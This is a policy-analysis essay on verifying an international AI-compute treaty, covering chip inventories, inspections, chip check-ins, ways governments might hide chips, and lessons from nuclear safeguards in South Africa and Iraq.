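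If inspectors accepted a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have about an 8% chance of noticing. That chance would reach 95% only if the government hid about 13,000 chips in a year. Estimating a factory's output from its usual failure rate is more like weighing plutonium than counting fuel assemblies, because the estimate has a margin of error. A government can stay within that margin by hiding chips slowly.

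Tracking deliveries of foreign memory would help inspectors only a little. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 1,000 secret chips would need 5,000 stacks. The factory would already need 700,000 stacks for the year's declared output, and the government could blame the extra 0.7% on breakage during packaging.

Inspectors could remove most of this uncertainty by testing the rejected dies, but they would have to work inside the factory, and the failure rate is one of the owner's most closely guarded secrets.

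Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible today to halt production at factories that inspectors can't track, because so few factories exist. However, they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Other governments could demand a halt, but the host government would have to enforce it.

### What inspectors would have to see

To take the quarterly sample of 3,000 chips, inspectors open at most 75 of the 3,125 eight-chip servers at each site. They have to read each chip's identifier from the silicon but don't need to see the data or AI models on the machine. Even so, a government may not want a rival's inspectors near a military or intelligence data centre.

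The draft treaty allows for this by letting the technical body treat sensitive sites differently, which might mean more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. That makes the agreement easier to sign, but inspectors would then rely most on automated monitoring at the sites where a state would find it easiest to hide something. Scher and colleagues recommend inspectors because they don't think automated monitoring can yet withstand a determined state.

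As a compromise, inspectors could work from a room at the gate. They would name 75 chips, and staff would bring out the servers containing them within, say, two hours. Inspectors would never enter the main building, and two hours would be too short to fetch a chip from a secret site in another province. Two hours might be enough if the secret site were nearby, so inspectors would also need to watch the roads.

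A government could also stage an inspection more convincingly than a smuggler could. In the Supermicro case, according to IAPS, one defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from the site's law firm. IAPS recommends checking the credentials of everyone who meets the inspectors against a list submitted earlier, but a government could issue genuine credentials to anyone. IAPS also recommends testing whether the equipment works, which would still help because a replica server would fail the test even if an official vouched for it.

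### When a government refuses entry

The United States and China could each veto the other's request for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, because the Executive Council has to agree unanimously. If both agreed, officials could watch the site from outside and search people and vehicles leaving it during the 24 hours before inspectors had to be let in.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. That rule wouldn't work on a council of two, so the draft would need to either add members to the council or grant a right to inspect without a vote.

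The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. This might be enough for consolidation, because inspectors would already have routine access to the declared sites, but it would be far too few for a dispersed regime. Visiting the owners of a random 3% of silent chips would take about 1,500 visits a year at the assumed failure rate, or about 300 in a country with a fifth of the chips. The government would therefore have to give foreign inspectors a routine right to visit thousands of private companies. Check-ins avoid putting inspectors in every data centre, but following up on missed check-ins could require access to more buildings than consolidation does.

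Refusing an inspection is itself a warning sign. In 1993 the IAEA used intelligence from member governments to demand a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was clear that something was wrong, but the inspectors still couldn't measure the plutonium.

A government that cheated openly could leave little time to respond. If it expelled the inspectors from one declared site in the reference case, the 25,000 chips there could finish the forbidden run in about 11 hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that measures for finding secret violations don't prevent open ones, so they rely on the threat of sanctions or stronger action. They also considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories, after which a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild, but rejected this because it would also end the useful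 work that chips do.

Consolidation helps after an open violation because other governments know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place. This would reliably stop a company, but it would stop a government only if the government cooperated or someone else disabled the site by force. If the same chips were spread among 10,000 owners, even force would be of little use.

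### A false "all well"

Researchers have shown that physical access can be enough to break the protections around a chip's secret key, and a government can have unlimited access to chips on its own territory.

If a government used copied keys to answer check-ins for the diverted chips, the alarm that comes after four days in the reference case would never come. False answers would be worse than silence, because the verifier would have evidence that the chips were where they should be and might send its inspectors elsewhere.

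A government that controls one key can defeat check-ins, but a gap in production records is harder to cover up. Suppose a Chinese site reports that one of its H100s never arrived. The chip's identifier still appears in the factory's list, the packaging plant's shipments, the server maker's parts list and the carrier's delivery note, and perhaps in inspectors' notes from earlier visits. The government has to change or explain away each of these entries, and several are in other countries. The advantage of records shrinks as the government controls more of the supply chain, because one official could then order all the changes.

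Each chip has its own key, so a government would have to obtain 1,000 keys to hide 1,000 chips this way. Ansari argues that even a highly capable state couldn't economically compromise thousands of chips one by one. But a government willing to wait four months would need only about a hundred keys.

Ansari considers a weakness introduced during design or manufacture more serious, because it would affect every chip in a production run. A government that controls the factory might also be able to keep copies of the keys. A rival therefore has most reason to doubt check-ins from the country that designs and makes the chips. For example, check-ins from Nvidia chips could reassure American officials about chips in Malaysia more easily than they could reassure Chinese officials about chips in Texas.

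Ansari proposes making cheating detectable instead of impossible. As with the IAEA's seals, a chip would be good enough if any attack on it left evidence that an examiner could find later. To get chips examined, IAPS proposes random return requests, in which an owner must send in a chosen chip at short notice. The arithmetic is the same as in a search for missing chips, so 3,000 requests would probably include at least one compromised chip if there were 1,000, but would probably miss them all if there were 100. The government might also retrieve the chip from its secret site and send it in on time, so the laboratory would have to recognise the signs of tampering.

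### When a whole country goes silent

A government could also order every data centre to stop sending check-ins. It might cite a cyberattack, or pass a law against connecting important computers to foreign servers. If a country with 200,000 of the million registered chips did this, the verifier would notice when the next check-ins were due, but it couldn't tell whether any of the chips had moved.

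Those 200,000 chips could finish the forbidden run in less than an hour and a half. Expiring licences would hardly help against a government with far more computing power than it needs, though they are useful against a thief with 1,000 chips. A seven-day licence would allow about 120 such runs before the chips stopped, and even a one-day licence would allow 17.

The government might instead keep 1,000 of the chips and reconnect the rest after a week. At the assumed failure rate of 5% a year, about 190 of the 200,000 would have broken during that week. The verifier would find about 1,190 still not checking in, and the government could blame a power surge. Inspectors would then have to ask for the supposedly dead chips, as they would with any other owner, and the government could not produce 1,000 of them.

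A slower version would be harder to challenge. The government could require more data centres each year to work offline for security reasons, and a foreign verifier could not prove that this was a pretext. A national limit on offline chips would have to be very low. If inspectors visited every offline chip once in 90 days, more than 130 offline chips would together have enough computing power to finish a run between visits. In a country with 200,000 chips, ordinary breakdowns would use up that allowance in about five days.

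Consolidation also depends on the government's continued cooperation, since it could cut off cameras and sensors just as easily. But the inspectors living near the sites could count the chips in person if the government let them in. If it refused, other governments would know that the network fault did not fully explain the lost connection.

### Who runs the verifier's server

Nvidia's experience in China shows that a check-in run by one side can look suspicious to the other. TRT World reports that an early version of Nvidia's location software relied on Nvidia's servers but was optional for customers. China's top cybersecurity regulator nevertheless questioned Nvidia about whether such features could be backdoors that gave the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia firmly denied.

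According to Transformer, the Chip Security Act appears to have contributed to the regulator's concern. Nvidia responded that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer points out that the bill doesn't require them, and that a chip's replies can be timed without them. The regulator's questions therefore give little reason to think Nvidia's chips are unsafe, and China has a commercial reason to discourage their use because it wants its companies to buy domestic ones. The questions are good evidence, though, that an optional service from a private company can cause distrust, and a compulsory service run by the American government would probably cause more.

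Nvidia's denial of a backdoor can't settle the matter either, because Chinese officials have no independent way to check it. Even without a backdoor, a rival that runs the server would learn how many chips a military site had, when they were switched on and how often they failed.

Handing the server to an international organisation would reduce this problem, but both governments would have to trust its staff. Each government could also run its own server, send random numbers to the other's chips and check the signatures itself, so neither would have to believe the other's log. Sharing one server's results wouldn't be enough, because its operator could choose the numbers in advance and have its own chips sign them before the chips disappeared. Even with two servers, both governments would still have to trust the keys in the chips.

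Licences are harder to share because whoever issues them can shut down someone else's data centres. Ansari rates remote shutdown as politically speculative for this reason, and notes that the IAEA cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely. Petrie and his colleagues have proposed requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments. With only two rival governments, "most" means both, so either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each would license its own chips. A majority vote is a safeguard only if the group includes other members whom both sides accept.

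### Could secure hardware replace inspectors?

The main disagreement is whether governments should wait for better chips or send inspectors now. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips into declared sites is currently the only feasible option short of destroying them, because existing chips have such limited security. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie explore how secure hardware could support a comprehensive international agreement with much less physical access.

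They would use the separate processor and tamper-resistant case that Petrie's group has proposed for AI chips. The processor could confirm, for example, that a chip had not contributed to a training run above the limit, without revealing the owner's model or data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes open-source hardware, whose design anyone can examine, because there may be no organisation that every country would trust to look deeply into its AI programme. An open design would answer part of the Chinese regulator's complaint. It wouldn't prove that the factory had followed the design, so each side would still want to take some finished chips apart.

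The two groups disagree less about timing than their conclusions suggest. Scher and colleagues take their estimate of two to five years from a 2024 report that Aarne co-wrote. The estimate applies to a government that might secretly try to break the hardware but would face serious consequences if caught. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues said they knew of no significant progress since that report. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a paper by proponents, warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

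Once the hardware is developed, it still has to be added to chips already in use. Scher and colleagues think owners could do this in one to two years, but only if governments were already tracking the chips. They estimate that a system able to withstand a state would be ready between late 2028 and late 2032. It would also need the register that consolidation produces.

Ansari is more pessimistic. He uses another estimate from Aarne's group, that development will take 18 months to four years and widespread use about four more years. He concludes that the most important mechanisms will take six to eight years or longer, which would mean 2032 to 2034 at the earliest, counting from his review's publication in April 2026. New hardware can be imposed on everyone because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, and he estimates that this concentration could weaken as early as 2032 or as late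 as 2036.

His ratings of individual mechanisms show where the difficulty lies.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Chip register | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location checks that time a chip's replies | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Attestation using existing commercial security features | Needs engineering but no basic research |
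| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Needs research and development |
| Remote shutdown | Needs research and development, and politically speculative |

These are one author's judgements from published work, and he notes that companies or intelligence agencies may have made progress in secret. They support Scher and colleagues' view of what would work against a government today. But they don't show that governments would accept inspectors, and a method can't detect anything unless governments agree to it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues would gather the chips into declared sites.

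The strongest recent evidence of progress concerns smugglers. In September 2026, IAPS rated timed location checks as highly effective and not invasive, and judged that the United States could introduce them in about a year. It recommends using them as a first line of detection, with video checks and visits when something looks wrong. However, IAPS considers a method worthwhile even if it only makes evasion more expensive. That standard makes sense for companies seeking a profit, but a government might be willing to pay the extra cost.

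IAPS also suggests that export controls could be a testing ground for international agreements. Export controls could test the servers, the registers and the procedures for following up alarms, but not how well a chip resists tampering by a government that has it in a laboratory. Scher and colleagues' staged plan includes a more relevant test, in which the United States and China would jointly try out methods of verifying chip use before signing the full agreement. If each side's engineers also tried to cheat the other's system during these trials, both governments would have better evidence than any published estimate.

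## What about chips that were never on the list?

Both methods start from the opening inventory, so a chip that never entered it can escape both. Suppose that in the invented year used for the chip balance, owners had 881,000 chips on the first day but declared 880,000. The hidden 1,000 are missing from the opening inventory and every later count, so the unaccounted balance is the same as if they didn't exist. Check-ins miss them too, because the verifier doesn't expect a message from a chip that nobody enrolled.

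Production and sales records can reveal chips missing from the list if they go back far enough. An inspector who knows that sellers delivered 920,000 chips before the agreement can ask what happened to the 40,000 that owners haven't declared.

Finding unlisted chips would be mainly a one-time problem for inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored facility, nobody can add to the hidden stock after the agreement begins. But they conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to become infeasible as dangerous training needs less computing.

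Waiting for hidden chips to wear out wouldn't help much. If 5% of the remaining chips failed each year, 857 out of 1,000 would still work after three years. If the computation needed for a given AI capability also fell by two-thirds each year, those 857 chips could do as much as about 23,000 could at the start. Limits on research would slow these efficiency gains, but nobody knows by how much.

### How many chips have no known owner?

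Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to report 20.2 million chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, leaving 4.5 million untraced.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but their figures only make sense as H100-equivalents. They attribute 1.12 million to China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies have legally bought about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia since 2022, and that Huawei shipped about 710,000 in 2024 and 2025, for a total of about 1.11 million. A count of physical chips would be higher, since Huawei alone shipped about 1.25 million in those two years.

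Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 also show who the traced owners are.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | About 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI | 0.85 |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, through legal channels | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |

The 15.7 million therefore belong to only seven companies. The last row covers everyone whose holdings Epoch AI didn't list separately, and many of them are easy to name. Epoch AI mentions dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that train their own models, and American national laboratories. The row also includes Tesla, although it told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. A regulator who could demand sales records would get most of the other names from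 Nvidia and its distributors.

Some chips in the last row are probably hidden. Epoch AI assumes that the chips Nvidia sold to its largest customers reached them, and that most smuggled chips passed through server makers or small Asian cloud companies. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents equals about a fifth of the row. Sales records for these chips would lead an inspector to a front company, which may no longer exist.

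Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The real limit is probably much lower, because they estimate that a million H100s would draw about 1,000 megawatts, which would be very hard to conceal.

Many chips also have an owner but no permanent location. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million may have been running. The rest would have been at server assemblers, in warehouses or in data centres awaiting power. If inspectors counted only working chips on the first day, they could miss several million that nobody was trying to hide.

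### Why estimates can't replace the sellers' lists

An opening inventory needs an identifier for each chip, but public figures are estimates based on revenue and prices. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million for the same period. An error of about 15% is good for an outside estimate, but the difference of 460,000 chips is 460 times the number diverted in the reference case.

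The estimates also leave out older chips. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020, but Epoch AI counts Nvidia's sales only from 2022. However, Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year, and the paperwork for it should be easier to find.

Chinese output is harder to establish. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. Epoch AI favours about 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gives more detail, and suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Until the United States tightened its export rules, Huawei relied on dies from TSMC and imported memory, so foreign companies' records could reveal part of its past output, but they would reveal less about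 chips made entirely in China.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, is easier to track because it is publicly listed. In its annual report, it reported making 127,673 chips in 2025 and selling 117,436. After excluding small chips for other devices, Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 135,000 AI chips over 2024 and 2025, equivalent to roughly 35,000 H100s. Epoch AI's ownership data don't cover Cambricon, so the 20.2 million figure excludes these chips. An inspector could not use Cambricon's report or the estimates for Huawei to find out where any particular chip went.

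### South Africa's old records

Nuclear inspectors have reconstructed a country's past production. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA. The declaration included highly enriched uranium from bombs that the country had secretly built and dismantled. The government admitted building the bombs only in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk said there had been six.

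IAEA inspectors compared South Africa's declared material with years of operating records from its enrichment plants. Enrichment divides natural uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part, and the uranium-235 in the two should add up to the amount that went in. The inspectors' early calculations did not balance. After more work on the records, the IAEA reported finding no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

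This is encouraging for reconciliation, but South Africa was a favourable case. Its government had given up the bombs, kept the records and let inspectors question the people who had run the programme. The IAEA also had only a few plants to check, whereas thousands of companies have bought AI chips. Even with these advantages, the IAEA could report only that it had found no evidence of hidden uranium, which is weaker than proof that none existed.

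Chips have the advantage of individual identifiers, but those scrapped before an agreement are a problem because nobody needed a certificate to scrap them. Suppose the owners of the 40,000 undeclared chips say they scrapped them all, when they scrapped 39,000 and hid 1,000. If inspectors asked for proof for 120 randomly chosen chips, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the hidden ones.

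That would help only if honest owners could prove what they had done. If owners had no paperwork for a fifth of the chips they really scrapped, the sample would include about 23 honest cases without proof and three dishonest ones. The number of honest cases without proof would vary by four or five from one sample to the next, so inspectors would not notice three extra cases. The parties to an agreement could reduce this problem by announcing, before it took effect, that owners should keep dead chips until an inspector had seen them.

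### Iraq's secret programme

Inspections limited to what a government has declared can miss secret work, as they did in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly verified the nuclear fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

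The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose model text its board approved in May 1997. A country that signs must report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples from surfaces, where traces of undeclared work may remain.

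The equivalent of nuclear inspections for chips would include a right to enter every building at a declared site, even those said to contain no AI chips. A government could hide 1,000 chips next door to 25,000 declared ones, where they would add only about 4% to the site's electricity use. The equivalent of reporting enrichment equipment would be reporting purchases of server parts, cooling equipment and high-capacity power connections. But unlike uranium, chips leave no dust behind, so an inspector who arrived after they had been removed might find only empty racks and cables.

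### How small a site can satellites find?

Inspectors could also search for buildings that contain undeclared chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites below 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) because smaller sites need less distinctive cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only about 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, so a small building with several would stand out.

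Ordinary air-cooled chillers can cool a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and can use the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer. It found every larger site in his sample but none of the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. Four sites are too few to say much about small data centres. Even a classifier that detected half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

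The amount of computing that fits under a limit in megawatts also depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip, which include the rest of the server equipment, 10 megawatts would run about 6,800 H100s or about 5,900 of Google's TPUv7 chips, which have the computing power of about 13,500 H100s. As chips become more efficient, a building that is just too small to spot can hold more computing power.

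Electricity records have similar limits, because a hidden cluster doesn't have to be in a building that anyone calls a data centre. A steady load of 100 kilowatts looks like that of a cold store or a telephone exchange. Even a 10-megawatt load could be a factory or one of the 137 large cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At an invented price of $10,000 a visit, inspecting all of them would cost $100 million to $300 million. Governments could afford that, but the inspections would miss clusters housed elsewhere.

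A government trying to hide a site would also control the electricity records and could generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think nobody could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling fans might reveal an underground site, but someone would have to place them nearby, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a whole country.

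Public searches for AI data centers have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. But Epoch AI finds candidate sites mainly through company announcements, news reports and existing databases, then checks them against satellite images and permits. This works well for companies that want publicity or need planning permission, but a secret military site might have no announcements or public permits to find.

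### MIRI's staged round-up

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty would deal with the largest clusters first. Scher and colleagues expect police and intelligence agencies to find chips by combining supply chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, informants and challenge inspections. The table compares their timetable with what someone outside the building might notice.

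| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Planned registration | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | A site drawing about 100 megawatts |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | Day 100 | A container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | Year 2 | Almost nothing, since two servers draw about 24 kilowatts |

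The largest clusters would be registered first and are also the easiest to find. The third step is probably the hardest. Authorities would have ten days to register clusters of about 1,000 chips, which are too small for satellites to detect reliably but could finish the forbidden run in 12 days. To find them, authorities would depend on owners' reports and sellers' records, and would need most of the records before the agreement began.

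The timetable also treats each cluster separately. As with offline chips, ten owners with 100 hidden chips each could train one model together. They would have until day 100 to register, and if they lost no efficiency they could reach the limit eight times before then. Real losses would reduce that number, but they would have to slow training more than eightfold to prevent even one run.

Authorities could make the early stages easier by collecting records before announcing a deadline. Sellers' records for the seven largest owners would cover about 78% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's data. These owners would probably cooperate with their own governments, since they already need accurate inventories for insurance and accounting. If authorities then traced 95% of the chips in the "everyone else" row, about 168,000 H100-equivalents would remain. Together, these could reach the limit in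 about 100 minutes, though they would almost certainly be in many places.

### Old chips under each method

Reconciliation can cover chips that have already been sold because the seller's records already exist. An inspector can start with the serial numbers of chips shipped in 2024, find the buyer and ask to see the chips. The chips don't need to be switched on, and the owner doesn't need to have agreed to anything when buying them. If the buyer has resold them, the inspector can follow the next invoice. The search ends when a buyer has disappeared, kept no records or lied. The inspector then knows which chips are missing but not where to look.

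An old chip can check in only if its owner installs new firmware, and many older models may lack the security features that firmware needs. For these models, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that devices outside the chip, such as sensors that measure a server's power use and network traffic, might do some of the same work. But the owner must either install the devices or let an inspector in to do it, and an owner who is hiding chips will refuse both.

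A regulator could pressure owners to enroll by withholding updates and repairs from unenrolled chips. This would probably persuade most honest companies, but a lack of support hasn't stopped the trade in smuggled chips.

Check-ins could still shorten the search for old chips. Suppose sellers' records list a million chips, and 970,000 of them send a valid check-in within the first month. Inspectors would then have to trace only the other 30,000, which would include broken, scrapped and stored chips as well as any that someone was hiding. At Shavit's rate, 120 inspectors could look for all of them in three months. Without check-ins, inspectors would need to count the full million or trust the owners' own lists. The sellers' records are essential in either case, because the verifier can't identify the 30,000 without knowing about the full million.

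The old chips that are hardest to detect are those that one country has designed, made and used itself, because no foreign seller has a record of them. For Huawei's chips made entirely in China, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese factory records, defectors and a search for buildings.
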